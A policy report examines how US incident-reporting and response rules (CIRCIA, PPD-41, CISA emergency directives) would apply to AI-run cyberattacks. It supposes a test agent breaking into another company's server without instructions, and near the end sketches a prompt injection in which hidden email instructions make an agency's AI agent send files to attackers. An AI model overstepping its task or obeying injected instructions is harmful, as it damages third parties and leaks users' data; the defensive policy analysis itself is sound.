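The rule would probably cover large AI developers, even though none of its 16 sector criteria mentions them. They work in information technology, a critical infrastructure sector, and are far too big to count as small businesses. A small developer would be covered if it knowingly supplied the federal government or maintained software with privileged access to computers or networks. An AI agent that controls a customer's machines may well be such software.

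It is less clear whether the weights of an open-weight model would count as software of this kind. Fein and colleagues also note that the final rule may or may not apply to organisations outside the United States. This matters because many leading open-weight models come from China.

Even a developer covered by the rule would not usually have to report that someone had used its model to attack others, because the duty falls on the organisation that "experiences" the incident. CISA explains in the proposal that a cloud company need not report harm to its customers, even if the attackers got in through the cloud company, unless its own business also suffers substantially. A developer whose model is misused has even less to report, because the attackers may have opened an account and used the service without breaking into the developer's systems.

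If CIRCIA had been in force in September 2025, Anthropic would probably not have had to report the spying campaign it found, even though it could see the whole campaign. The few organisations that the attackers got into would have had to report if the rule covered them and the effects were serious enough, but each could see only its own intrusion.

There are reasons to be cautious about extending the duty to developers. They would have to decide which of their customers' many conversations were part of an attack, and they might report many legitimate security testers to be safe. CIRCIA also leaves in place the Stored Communications Act, a privacy law that limits what providers of communications and remote computing services may disclose. But Congress could confine the duty to attacks that a developer has already investigated and confirmed. Anthropic had done this before it contacted the authorities,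 so a short report to CISA would have added little work.

Developers would have to report some attacks on themselves. The theft of an unreleased model's weights would very likely count as a substantial loss of confidentiality, as would a large theft of customers' conversations. An attack that took a hosted model offline for a day would probably count as a disruption of business.

The results are odder when an AI system attacks without instructions. Suppose a developer is testing an agent, and it breaks into another company's server. The other company would have to report the incident if the rule covered that company and the effects were serious. The developer would not have to report it under the rule, because nothing happened to its own systems, though some states have separate reporting rules for AI developers.

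CIRCIA also excludes incidents that someone causes in good faith at the request of the system's owner, such as a penetration test that goes wrong. CISA extends this exclusion to the effects on other organisations. If a cloud company authorises a test of its own systems and the test accidentally cuts off a hospital, neither the company nor the hospital has to report. The same would presumably be true if an AI agent carried out the test, so CISA might never hear about an accident that the agent's other users would want to know about.

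### Attacks that fail

CIRCIA is narrower than PPD-41 because Congress left out incidents that posed an imminent danger but never an actual one. Blocked phishing emails, failed logins and routine scans do not count, and malicious software that an antivirus program catches before it runs typically does not either. Under the proposal, victims would probably not have to report an intruder they quickly detected and removed before the intruder did much.

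In the earlier example of a gang whose agents attacked 60 water utilities overnight and got into nine, CISA would receive nine reports at most. It would not learn that the agents had failed at the other 51, or which defences had stopped them. That matters because the way an intruder reacts to failed attempts can be the clearest evidence that AI was involved.

Requiring everyone to report every failed attack would be unworkable, because any system connected to the internet faces them constantly. The case for requiring a report is much stronger when an AI agent gets in and automatic defences cut it off minutes later. CISA and the FBI are urging organisations to contain intruders faster, and those that succeed will have fewer incidents they must report. They can still report the others voluntarily, with the same legal protections.

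### A water company's deadlines

Suppose the final rule matches the proposal and is in force by June 2027. A criminal gang uses an AI agent to attack a privately owned water company that serves 41,000 people. The rule covers the company because it serves more than 3,300 people.

| Time | What happens | Effect under CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 7 June, 01:10 | The agent logs in with a stolen password | None, because nobody has noticed |
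| Monday, 03:50 | The agent has copied customer records and locked the computers that control chemical dosing | None yet |
| Monday, 07:30 | The morning shift finds the screens locked and runs the plant by hand | None while staff reasonably think it is a technical fault |
| Monday, 11:00 | The IT manager finds the strange login and concludes that an intruder locked the computers | The 72 hours begin |
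| Thursday 10 June, 11:00 | The company submits its report at the last minute | The incident report is due |
| Friday 11 June, 09:00 | The company pays a ransom | The 24 hours begin |
| Friday, 11:00 | CISA shares the report with other federal agencies | CISA's deadline for doing so |
| Saturday 12 June, 09:00 | The company reports the payment | The ransom report is due, as a supplement |
| Monday 21 June | Investigators find the agent's notes, which list 14 other utilities as targets | The company must "promptly" tell CISA |

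The agent finished its work in two hours and forty minutes. CISA heard about the break-in almost 82 hours after it happened, and the Environmental Protection Agency, the sector agency for water, might have had to wait another day. By then the agent could have attacked all 14 of the other utilities. Although the company had met every deadline, CISA would not learn of the list until two weeks after the attack.

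A sensible manager would have called CISA or the FBI on Monday morning. But staff who are running a water plant by hand have more urgent things to do than fill in a long form, which is partly why the law allows 72 hours to report. One solution would be for victims to send a very short notice within a few hours and the full report later. CISA could encourage this under the present law, but only Congress could make it compulsory.

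If the company had said nothing and CISA had read about the attack in a local newspaper, CISA could have asked the company for information on Thursday 17 June. It could then have issued a subpoena on Sunday 20 June at the earliest. If the city had owned the utility, CISA could not have issued a subpoena.

CIRCIA would be more useful against a campaign that lasts weeks. Reports from the first few victims could show CISA which passwords, file names and weaknesses the agents were using, and CISA could then warn the utilities the gang had not yet reached. CISA would also get a more complete set of reports than it does now, because victims that would rather stay quiet would have to report too.

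### Complaints from industry

Many speakers at the June town halls argued that the rule would cover too many organisations. Speakers often asked CISA to drop the size test. Several also warned that companies would overwhelm CISA with information of little value. Fein and colleagues write that CISA did not commit to these changes, but officials repeatedly asked for specific wording and objective criteria they could use.

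Dropping the size test could leave the largest meat and grain companies outside the rule, because none of the sector criteria covers food processing. It could also exclude a large AI developer, unless the developer sold to the government or its software met one of the technical criteria.

The worry about too many reports is reasonable, since CISA was still trying to fill hundreds of critical vacancies in September 2026, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026). But AI-run attacks make reports of small incidents more valuable. An AI agent can break into forty companies and do little at each, and the attack may look serious only when someone compares the cases. CISA will need enough staff, or good enough software, to make that comparison quickly.

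Speakers also objected to how much they would have to tell CISA within 72 hours. Officials replied that companies could send what they knew and add the rest in supplemental reports. Some speakers feared that CISA would collect details about companies' defences and unrepaired weaknesses that attackers would want to steal. The recent breaches at federal departments make this fear hard to dismiss. CISA acknowledged the problem and invited suggestions for shortening the list of required information.

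The other main complaint is duplication. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a post by a security consultancy, notes that a utility may have to report one incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. CIRCIA partly addresses this by exempting a company from reporting to CISA if it must already give another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time, and that agency has an agreement to share the reports with CISA. But CISA's proposal did not identify any existing requirement that would qualify. At the town halls, CISA promised to coordinate with other agencies but did not offer to relax the "substantially similar" test.

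Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director, responded to the complaint in late September by saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into making the final rule fit existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Nobody outside the government can check this until the rule's text is published. CIRCIA also leaves other agencies' authority unchanged, so CISA can excuse a company from reporting to CISA but not from reporting to the SEC or a state.

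## Deciding who leads under Presidential Policy Directive 41

When the first reports of an AI-run attack come in, officials have to decide whether the attack is a significant cyber incident. If it is, CISA, the FBI and the intelligence agencies can set up a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, a temporary body for planning the response together. Otherwise, each agency does its usual job and keeps the others informed.

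PPD-41, published as the White House's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), coordinates powers that agencies already have and creates no new ones. Each agency keeps control of its own staff and equipment unless the agency heads agree otherwise. A coordination group can make sure CISA knows that the FBI is about to seize a server CISA's analysts are watching, but it can't make the FBI send more investigators or make a hospital disconnect a server.

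### The test and the severity scale

An incident counts as significant if it is likely to do demonstrable harm, so officials can act before the harm occurs. PPD-41 does not define "demonstrable", which gives them considerable discretion over which incidents qualify.

In 2016 the federal cyber centres turned this test into a scale from 0 to 5. An incident at level 3 or above counts as significant. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* (2023) use matching levels.

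| Level | Name | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Nothing of consequence, or no evidence that anything happened |
| 1 | Low | Unlikely to affect public health or safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations, civil liberties or public confidence |
| 2 | Medium | May affect one of these |
| 3 | High | Likely to have a demonstrable effect on one of these |
| 4 | Severe | Likely to have a significant effect on one of these, leaving aside public confidence |
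| 5 | Emergency | An imminent threat to critical infrastructure services on a wide scale, to the stability of the national government or to American lives |

A loss of public confidence can raise an incident to level 3 but no higher. A wave of AI-run attacks that frightened the country without doing much damage could therefore justify a coordination group, but it would not count as severe.

CISA scores incidents at federal agencies. The affected agency reports what happened, and CISA's analysts assess who the attacker is, which other industries depend on the victim, and how bad the effects could get. The scoring system has no separate factor for how fast an attack spreads. Analysts could consider speed when they estimate the potential effects, but they would have to think of it themselves.

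The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) automatically classes a breach at a federal agency as significant if the agency must treat it as a "major incident" under federal information security law. The White House budget office sets the criteria for major incidents, which have for years included a breach of 100,000 or more people's personal data. Officials would still have to apply the general test to a breach at a private company, even one involving ten times as many records.

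Ihme and colleagues studied three well-known attacks and found that two never met the threshold, the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline and the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments. After Colonial shut down a pipeline that carries fuel from Texas to the East Coast, drivers bought fuel in a panic, prices rose, and President Joe Biden declared an emergency. On a plain reading of PPD-41, that was demonstrable harm to the economy. So even a very damaging AI-run attack might not lead officials to form a coordination group.

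### Scoring an attack on nine water utilities

In the earlier example, a gang's AI agents attack sixty water utilities overnight and get into nine. At seven, the agents only copy customers' records. At the other two, which together serve 58,000 people, they also lock the computers that control chemical dosing. Staff run both plants by hand, and the water stays safe.

If officials score each utility separately, no single incident reaches the threshold. The seven thefts are at level 1, and the two locked plants are at level 2 because a mistake in manual dosing may affect public health.

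Two days later, an FBI analyst notices the same unusual file name on servers at all nine utilities. PPD-41 lets officials judge related incidents together. As a group, these probably reach level 3, because a gang that has locked two plants and is still attacking others is likely to harm public health or at least public confidence. The attack would reach level 4 if the agents made a large city's water unsafe, and level 5 if they were about to cut off the water supply across several states.

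The score rose to level 3 without any new damage because an analyst connected the cases. The analyst could not have done so if each utility had told only its own IT contractor. Until the CIRCIA rule takes effect, that law does not stop a utility from telling only its contractor.

### Who leads and who can convene a group

The lead agencies are the same whoever the attacker is. The FBI leads threat response, CISA leads asset response and ODNI leads intelligence support. Officials can therefore start work before they know whether the attacker is a teenager, a gang or a foreign spy service.

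A federal agency under attack has to keep its own services running, and it decides when to switch its affected systems back on. If the incident has affected several agencies, the lead agencies and the Office of Management and Budget send a written recommendation on when to restore systems, but the agency that owns each system still decides.

A White House committee called the Cyber Response Group sets policy for significant incidents and settles disputes that a coordination group cannot. Its members generally include senior officials from the main departments, the FBI, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA). It can refer harder questions to the Deputies Committee of the National Security Council, where the departments' second-ranking officials usually meet.

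It is less clear who chairs the Cyber Response Group. The annex gives the job to the president's cybersecurity coordinator "or an equivalent successor". The first Trump administration abolished that post in 2018, as Frazier recounts in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (2026), and Congress created the office of the National Cyber Director in 2021. The successor could be the director or someone on the National Security Council's staff. Agencies need to know which before a crisis, because they would take disputes to the chair.

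There are three ways to start a coordination group:

- The Cyber Response Group, the Deputies Committee or the Principals Committee, which consists of cabinet-level officials, can order one.
- Two or more agencies that usually attend the Cyber Response Group can ask for one.
- The government must form one if a significant incident affects certain companies. These are companies that the Secretary of Homeland Security has identified as so important that a cyber incident there could be catastrophic for a region or the whole country.

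A request from two agencies may be the quickest way to form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. If AI agents attacked power companies, the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security could request one without waiting for cabinet members to meet. However, PPD-41 sets no deadline for forming the group.

The FBI, CISA and ODNI normally belong to every Cyber Unified Coordination Group, and the sector agency for any affected industry joins them. Each agency must send senior executives and staff. The group can also invite state governments, foreign partners and companies. It dissolves when the response no longer needs several agencies or special procedures, and a review of its work must reach the Cyber Response Group within 30 days.

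### SolarWinds, from discovery to the end of the group

The attack on SolarWinds is a well-documented test of these rules. SolarWinds makes software that organisations use to manage their networks. Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in updates to its Orion program, which had about 18,000 customers, including several federal departments. Because Orion could monitor a customer's whole network, the updates gave the spies a good starting point for spying on it.

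The attackers went undetected for about nine months. In November 2020, Microsoft and the security company FireEye noticed unusual activity, and FireEye told SolarWinds in early December. Private companies found the intrusion, although the federal government had spent billions of dollars on a system for detecting intrusions.

CISA issued an emergency directive on 13 December telling federal civilian agencies how to protect themselves. SolarWinds reported the attack to the Securities and Exchange Commission the next day. On 16 December the National Security Council activated a coordination group, according to *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The group's members were CISA, the FBI and ODNI, with support from the NSA.

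CISA had therefore issued its most urgent order three days before the group existed. According to Ihme and colleagues, CISA reported by mid-December that agencies had disconnected or disabled all compromised federal systems. The group's main contribution came later, when it attributed the attack to Russia on 5 January 2021 and, by February, had confirmed that the spies had compromised nine federal agencies. According to GAO's *Hacks Bring New Urgency*, the group also issued advisories, alerts and tools that helped agencies investigate their own networks.

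The NSA, the government's best-equipped intelligence agency, had trouble following the attackers because they worked from inside the United States, where the law restricts its surveillance. Attackers who direct AI agents from rented American servers could create the same problem.

On 15 April Biden imposed sanctions on Russia. The White House stood the group down on 19 April, 124 days after it was formed.

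For the first two months nobody was in overall charge. In mid-February the new administration gave the job to Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security advisor for cyber and emerging technology. Ihme and colleagues argue that the response suffered again after April, because no one took over the group's coordinating role. A month later, most federal agencies had still not filed their legally required reports on the attack.

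This is good evidence that work was left undone, but weaker evidence that a lead agency would have got it done, because the agencies already had a legal duty to report. It is harder to rebut the article's finding that affected state and local governments reportedly got little or no federal help, and that the government had no established fund to pay for any.

### What changed with Exchange

In early March 2021, while the SolarWinds group was still working, Microsoft disclosed flaws in Exchange, its email server software, that hackers linked to China were already using. The White House formed a second coordination group and included private companies. The Biden administration said the government had never included companies in such a group before, according to The Washington Times (2021).

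In GAO's more modest account, agencies told auditors that the Exchange group involved companies in "a more robust manner" than earlier groups had. PPD-41 had allowed companies to participate since 2016, so officials needed no new authority to offer them a larger role.

Companies took part in both the senior discussions and the technical work. ExecutiveGov's *Anne Neuberger Offers Update on Government's Response to Recent Cyber Incidents* reports that the private sector helped develop a one-click Microsoft tool that sped up patching. A tool like this matters most to small organisations, which may run their own email server without staff who know how to secure it.

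The White House ended both groups on the same day in April. Its *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology* (2021) attributed the decision to "vastly increased patching and reduction in victims", and listed the companies' participation among the innovations to keep. It is hard to say how much of the patching was due to the group, since Microsoft would have wanted its customers to install the fixes anyway.

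### The Secretary's power to declare an incident

In November 2021, Congress addressed the lack of money that SolarWinds had exposed by passing the Cyber Response and Recovery Act as part of the infrastructure law. The Act allows the Secretary of Homeland Security to declare a significant incident and draw on a special fund. This power is separate from PPD-41, so the Secretary can declare an incident without a coordination group, and forming a group does not release any of the money.

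The Act's definition of a significant incident closely follows PPD-41's but leaves out national security systems. The Secretary must find that such an incident has happened or is likely to happen imminently, and that the government's other resources are likely insufficient. The Secretary must also consult the National Cyber Director and cannot delegate the decision.

A declaration lasts up to 120 days, and the Secretary can renew it. While it is in force, CISA's director coordinates all federal agencies' asset response. CISA can use the fund to hunt for intruders, analyse malicious software and help victims repair their systems, and it can give grants for new equipment. Federal agencies, state, local and tribal governments, and private companies can all receive this help. A declaration does not let anyone order a company to accept help.

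Congress gave the fund $100 million, split into $20 million a year from fiscal year 2022 through 2026. The money remains available until 30 September 2028. The Secretary's power to make declarations expires in November 2028, seven years after the law passed.

The Secretary must publish any declaration in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, within 72 hours. As of 5 December 2026, no Secretary appears to have made one. This may be partly because a Secretary can make one only if other resources fall short. A Secretary might also hesitate to announce publicly that the government cannot cope.

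The fund would cover only a small part of the recovery costs in a widespread attack. SolarWinds alone spent about $40 million on recovery in the first nine months, according to Ihme and colleagues. If AI agents damaged 400 small utilities and the government split the entire fund equally, each would get $250,000. That might pay for an investigation and some new computers, but probably not for a new control system.

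The power does suit fast attacks in one respect, because the Secretary can declare an incident that is about to happen. The department can also arrange contracts with outside specialists before any declaration. If the gang's agents had entered nine utilities and had a list of 51 more, CISA could use the fund to help the 51 before the agents got in.

### How the rules fit AI-run attacks

PPD-41 covers a campaign of many small intrusions, but officials have to recognise in time that the intrusions are related. The directive makes linking cases part of threat response, so the job falls mainly to the FBI, which can only link cases it knows about. A careful attacker could also make the cases harder to link by having AI agents use different file names and servers for each victim. Skilled human attackers do this too, but AI agents could do it for hundreds of victims with little extra effort.

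Agencies could prepare for this by agreeing in advance when to ask for a group. For example, the FBI and CISA might agree to request one whenever they find the same attack tool at twenty organisations in different states within a day. They would sometimes convene a group unnecessarily, which would take up some senior officials' time. PPD-41 already allows two agencies to make the request, so the president would not have to change the directive.

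A more serious problem is that a coordination group can take days to start work. The SolarWinds group began three days after CISA's emergency directive. A coordination group could not have stopped the intrusions that Canadian officials dealt with in 2026, which took less than three hours. It would be more useful in the days after an intrusion, when officials must decide which other organisations to warn and where to send the few available specialists.

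Officials could also convene a group before an attack, because PPD-41 allows them to treat a vulnerability as a cyber incident. They could do so over a newly discovered flaw in widely used software if attackers were likely to exploit it on a large scale. Using this option more often would make sense because AI agents can quickly try one flaw on thousands of machines.

Uncertainty about the attacker need not delay any of this. The SolarWinds coordination group formed 20 days before it publicly named Russia, and the FBI would lead threat response even if nobody had ordered the attack. Attribution matters more for later steps, because the government must know whom to sanction and the NSA has more freedom to operate abroad.

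AI developers are not guaranteed a place in a coordination group. Sector agencies must join when an attack affects their industries, but AI falls under the information technology sector, whose agency is the Department of Homeland Security. The Commerce Department, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, usually attends the Cyber Response Group and could bring in people who test AI models. But neither department can see a developer's records of how customers use its model.

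PPD-41 directs the lead agencies to work with "affected entities", which most naturally means victims, and a developer whose model the attackers used may not be one. The Unified Coordination Group can still invite the developer, as the group formed for the 2021 Microsoft Exchange hacks invited companies. There is a good case for doing so early, because the developer of a hosted model can close the attackers' accounts itself, whereas Microsoft had to wait for customers to install its patch.

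A permanent seat for developers is harder to justify. The attackers may be using an open-weight model whose developer knows nothing about the attack. If several American developers each had a seat, they would hear sensitive information about victims, rivals and criminal investigations, often without being able to help. The agencies would do better to keep a current list of people at each developer whom they can call at any hour, and invite only the company whose model is involved. If officials didn't know which model that was, they would have to ask several developers.

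### Whether one agency should be in charge

Andrew Faulhaber, a visiting fellow at CSIS, thinks the current system would break down in a large AI-driven attack. In the essay discussed earlier, he points out that CISA is the national coordinator for such an attack but lacks clear authority to direct the rest of the government. He wants to give a lead organisation, such as CISA, more authority and to set up a physical operations centre for the coordination group.

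He argues for putting officials in one building because an attack on several industries could also disrupt telephone and internet services, and they would then have trouble coordinating from separate offices. He would bring together CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy, the military, the intelligence agencies and the affected state and local governments. He would start from the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which CISA plans with companies and foreign partners.

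Faulhaber is mostly right about CISA's authority. It can issue emergency directives about the security of civilian agencies' networks, but it cannot tell the FBI which server to seize or the Pentagon where to send its specialists. The coordination group is a little more formal than he says, because PPD-41 requires agencies to send senior executives, but those executives do not have to agree on anything.

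The operations centre is the easier proposal, because PPD-41 would not need to change and agencies could test the centre in an exercise first. But many specialists need the classified systems and equipment in their own offices, and an attacker could try to disrupt the centre. Satellite phones and a tested backup network might solve much of the communications problem for less money. The centre would still help with decisions that require people from several agencies to look at the same evidence. Faulhaber's list of participants leaves out AI developers, whom the centre would most need to reach during an AI-driven attack.

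Giving CISA command over the other agencies would be a much bigger change. The president could order agencies to follow CISA's lead within the law, but could not transfer powers that Congress has given to a specific agency. CISA is also a weaker candidate than it used to be because it had lost at least a third of its staff by March 2026, according to Axios' *Trump administration drops first cybersecurity strategy of second term* (2026).

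The argument for flexible coordination is that different attacks need different leaders. The Department of Energy knows how to restart a power grid safely, while the Treasury Department knows which bank failures could spread. A permanent commander would have to ask these departments for advice and might overrule them on matters they understand better. There is also some evidence that coordination works. According to ExecutiveGov, GAO found that the 2021 groups helped agencies and companies work together by serving as a central forum. However, that finding draws heavily on what the participating agencies told GAO, and they had little reason to ask for a commander with authority over them.

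Flexibility works badly when two agencies disagree and time is short. Suppose the FBI wants to watch the gang's server for two more days to identify all the victims, but CISA wants to warn every water utility at once, which would alert the gang. Both positions are reasonable. Under PPD-41, the dispute would go to the Cyber Response Group and perhaps to the Deputies Committee. By the time they met, the gang's AI agents might have finished the attack. The government can fix this without putting one agency in charge of everything. It needs one official who can settle such disputes within an hour, and everyone involved has to know who that is.

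Neuberger's appointment in 2021 shows that a president can name such a person without rewriting the directive. It also shows the drawback of waiting, because the group had already worked for two months without one.

The National Cyber Director's office is weak, though the director might seem the obvious choice to lead. Frazier cites an earlier analysis by John Costello and Mark Montgomery, who found that the director has few powers the president did not already have and depends on the president's confidence. In spring 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly did more than Sean Cairncross, then the director, to push for an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. President Trump pulled the order hours before he was due to sign it, and neither Bessent nor Cairncross had advance notice. According to ExecutiveGov, Cairncross said while he was director that the government had never had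 "a single point of cyber coordination" and that he wanted his office to become one.

Frazier wants Congress to give the director "lead responsibility" for the response to emerging cyber risks. His model is the US Trade Representative, whom Congress gave primary responsibility for trade policy after the State Department had led it for decades. A similar law would make it clearer whom agencies should call, and later presidents could not simply cancel it. But the director would still struggle if the president ignored them.

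Jay Clayton is acting National Cyber Director, Director of National Intelligence and head of the White House's AI task force. Holding all three jobs may let him settle some disputes that would once have needed a meeting, but the arrangement is temporary, and he leads neither the FBI nor CISA.

Geller reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) that public discussion of the task force has left out CISA. Experts told him that the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without CISA. If the task force took charge during an attack, officials would have to work out how its decisions fit with those of a coordination group in which CISA leads asset response.

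### The revisions still under way

The government has been trying to update both PPD-41 and the National Cyber Incident Response Plan. The directive ordered the first plan, which appeared in 2016. CISA released a draft update of the plan on 16 December 2024 and, after an extension, took comments until 14 February 2025. It does not appear to have published a final version, so the 2016 plan seems to remain the official one.

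The draft would make some practical improvements. SecurityWeek, a trade news site, reports that it places the decision about whether an incident is significant in the detection phase, before containment and recovery. That order suits fast attacks, provided nobody waits for the decision before disconnecting an infected machine. The draft also states that it cannot cover every need and that further planning documents will follow.

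Some companies want to go further. The biggest goal of the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a new industry coalition, is to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis, according to *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026).

The review of PPD-41 has produced even less public output. The Nextgov/FCW report of December 2025 relied on four unnamed people, who warned that the plans might change. They expected the review to be part of implementing a new cyber strategy and to also cover the rules for offensive cyber operations and for protecting critical infrastructure.

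The White House published the strategy on 6 March 2026. Matthew Ferren points out in *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short* that it has only four pages of substance, and Cairncross described it as a high-level statement of intent. According to CyberScoop, Cairncross also announced an "interagency cell" that month to confront hackers, which would include the Justice and State departments, the FBI and the Pentagon. If the cell handles operations against attackers, its work could overlap with the FBI's threat response, so the two would need to agree who acts first.

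In its June 2026 memorandum on national security systems, the White House rescinded two other directives but did not rescind or replace PPD-41. The memorandum also states that it does not implicitly alter existing presidential directives. *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity*, a list kept by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, still included PPD-41 that month. This suggests that the directive remains in force, although the review could be continuing in private.

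Officials responding to an attack this winter would be working from a directive and a plan that are both ten years old. The plan does not mention CISA, because Congress did not create the agency until 2018.

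## Ordering federal agencies to act through emergency directives

CISA can order federal civilian agencies to protect their networks without waiting for a coordination group, as it did in the SolarWinds attack. The agencies are legally required to comply, which makes this CISA's most forceful power during an attack. But the power covers only federal civilian agencies, and many of them have missed the deadlines in earlier orders.

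### What the law allows

Congress created emergency directives in 2015 when it amended the main law on federal information security, 44 U.S.C. § 3553. The law authorizes the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue them, but in practice CISA does so.

The Secretary can issue an emergency directive in response to a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or incident that poses a substantial threat to an agency's information security. CISA can therefore act before anyone has confirmed a break-in. The same standard applies whether the attacker is a person or an AI system.

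A directive can require "any lawful action" in the operation of a system that handles agency information, if the aim is to protect the system or reduce the threat. CISA can tell agencies to install a patch, cancel passwords, hand over logs or unplug a machine. It must give its reasons, state how long the directive will last and choose the least intrusive means possible in the circumstances.

The law sets no minimum time for agencies to comply, so CISA could give them one hour if an attack required it. Under CIRCIA, by contrast, CISA can't make a private company report an attack in less than 72 hours.

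A binding operational directive, CISA's standing kind of order, is also defined in statute as a "compulsory direction to an agency" (GovInfo). CISA can issue one over a "risk" that is neither substantial nor urgent, and it does not have to set an end date. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) can revise or repeal a binding operational directive that conflicts with its policies.

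If a threat is imminent and even an emergency directive would probably come too late, the Secretary can also use the government's intrusion detection and prevention technology to protect an agency's systems. This technology monitors traffic entering and leaving agencies' networks and can block some of it. The Secretary must first notify OMB and the agency's leaders, but the law does not require the agency's consent.

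This power could suit an attack by AI agents that move faster than agencies can follow orders. However, the Secretary must make the decision personally, whatever the hour, and the technology can block only traffic that it identifies as hostile. It failed to identify the hostile traffic in the SolarWinds attack.

Thanks to a 2021 amendment, CISA can also search agencies' systems for intruders without the invitation it needs on a private network.

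### Which systems CISA can direct

| System | Does a CISA directive bind it? | Who can give orders |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system at a civilian agency | Yes | CISA, acting for the Secretary |
| Contractor's system that handles a civilian agency's information | Only through the agency | The agency, under its contract |
| National security system | No | The director of the National Security Agency |
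| Pentagon or intelligence system vital to its owner's mission | No | The Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence |
| State or local government system | No | That government |
| Private company's system | No | The company, subject to any regulator |

CISA's power depends on what a system does as well as which department owns it. Under Title 44, a system is a national security system if it involves intelligence work, secret codes, or the command of military forces or weapons, or if it is critical to a military or intelligence mission. Systems that hold properly classified information also count. CISA cannot direct these systems, even when a civilian department owns them.

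The law separately excludes systems run by or for the Pentagon or an intelligence agency if a breach would have a "debilitating impact" on its mission. On a literal reading, CISA could still issue directives covering minor Pentagon systems, such as one for booking meeting rooms, but it does not seem to read the law that way. Chris Butera, its acting head of cybersecurity, said in June 2026 that "our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch", according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*.

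The president designates a National Manager for National Security Systems, whose requirements apply to the intelligence agencies' systems, according to GovInfo. The director of the National Security Agency holds that role. Title 44 does not require the director's emergency directives to set the same deadlines as CISA's, even when both concern the same flaw.

### The Cisco directive of February 2026

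On 25 February 2026, CISA issued Emergency Directive 26-03 about Cisco's SD-WAN products, which organisations use to connect and manage networks at different sites. Attackers were already exploiting flaws in these products. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Critical vulnerability affecting Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN* (2026), the attackers added rogue devices to victims' networks, which gave them administrative access and let them stay in the networks long-term.

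Agencies had until 11:59 p.m. on Thursday to find their affected systems and send CISA a list. They had until 5 p.m. on Friday to install Cisco's updates for two flaws, the government technology site MeriTalk (2026) reported. CISA and its foreign partners also urged organisations to save logs and snapshots of these systems and to look for signs that intruders had already broken in.

The Canadian centre's alert gives 27 February, the day of CISA's deadline, as the estimated release date for one of the fixes. An agency that needed that fix might have had only a few hours to install it.

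The directive reached contractors through FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use, which emailed every provider in its marketplace that Wednesday evening. FedRAMP's *Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems* (2026) told them to find any affected equipment, install the updates and report back by the same Friday deadline, about 47 hours later. Even providers with no affected equipment had to fill in the reporting form. CISA could not order providers to comply, but FedRAMP warned that it might take corrective action against those whose response fell short, which gave them a commercial reason to do so.

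Water companies received only advice, although the same attackers were breaking into companies in several industries. WaterISAC's *CISA Sends Emergency Directive to Mitigate Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a notice from the water industry's threat-sharing group, urged utilities to follow the directive but explained that only federal civilian agencies had to.

CISA did this during a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security, with some of its staff working without pay. On 11 March, CISA (2026) added new required actions and told agencies to report on the logs they were sending it. The update also covered equipment that outside companies hosted for agencies. The first deadlines passed within three days, but the wider response took more than two weeks.

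Three days is fast for an order covering about a hundred agencies, but the intrusions in Canada took only three hours. Even the deadline for listing the equipment was more than a day away.

Agencies could save some of that time by keeping a current list of their equipment, but many do not. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) examined whether 22 large civilian agencies had listed their networked devices, such as building controls and laboratory equipment, as OMB had told them to do by September 2024. Two years after that deadline, 15 had a list, 11 were keeping it up to date, and only seven met all of OMB's requirements. Agencies may well keep better records of their main network equipment than of these devices. But if a directive concerned a device that nobody had listed, staff would have to locate it before starting the fix.

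### Could CISA cut agencies off from an AI model?

In an AI-driven crisis, the dangerous product might be an AI model or agent that the agencies themselves use. Two earlier orders show how CISA could deal with it.

The first concerned Ivanti, whose products let staff connect to an office network remotely. In January 2024, attackers were exploiting flaws in these products, and CISA issued an emergency directive that required temporary protections. After attackers found ways around these protections, CISA told agencies on 31 January to disconnect the affected products by the end of 2 February. Agencies could reconnect them only after resetting and updating them.

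The second was a binding operational directive from September 2017 that required agencies to remove antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The Department of Homeland Security was worried about the company's ties to Russian intelligence and about Russian laws that could force the company to help it. Agencies had 30 days to find the software and 60 to plan its removal, and they had to start removing it after 90. Kaspersky sued over the directive and a later Act of Congress that banned its products, and lost both cases.

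An AI agent that reads an agency's emails or files is handling agency information, so the words "any lawful action" seem broad enough to let CISA order agencies to disconnect it. Suppose attackers learn to make a popular agent send them files by hiding instructions in ordinary emails, and 37 agencies use that agent. CISA could tell all 37 to cancel the agent's passwords and block its connections by that evening, much as it did with Ivanti.

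The Kaspersky order is the closer precedent if officials distrust the developer itself, for example because a foreign government could force it to alter the model. There may be no specific flaw to fix, and the risk will not go away in a few weeks, so a binding operational directive would fit better than an emergency directive. CISA could still issue an emergency directive first if it suspected that the developer had already tampered with the model.

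The requirement to use the least intrusive means would limit an emergency directive. If CISA could make the agent safe by blocking it from sending files, removing the agent altogether would be hard to justify. Some agencies may also be using the same model to look for intruders, and removing it would deprive them of that help during an attack.

Agencies might find it harder to locate the model than to switch it off. The Kaspersky order did not cover Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. AI models are also often built into other products, such as an email filter or a program for handling benefit claims, and an agency may not know which model its supplier uses. CISA could ask agencies to list the models they use, but many would have to ask their suppliers.

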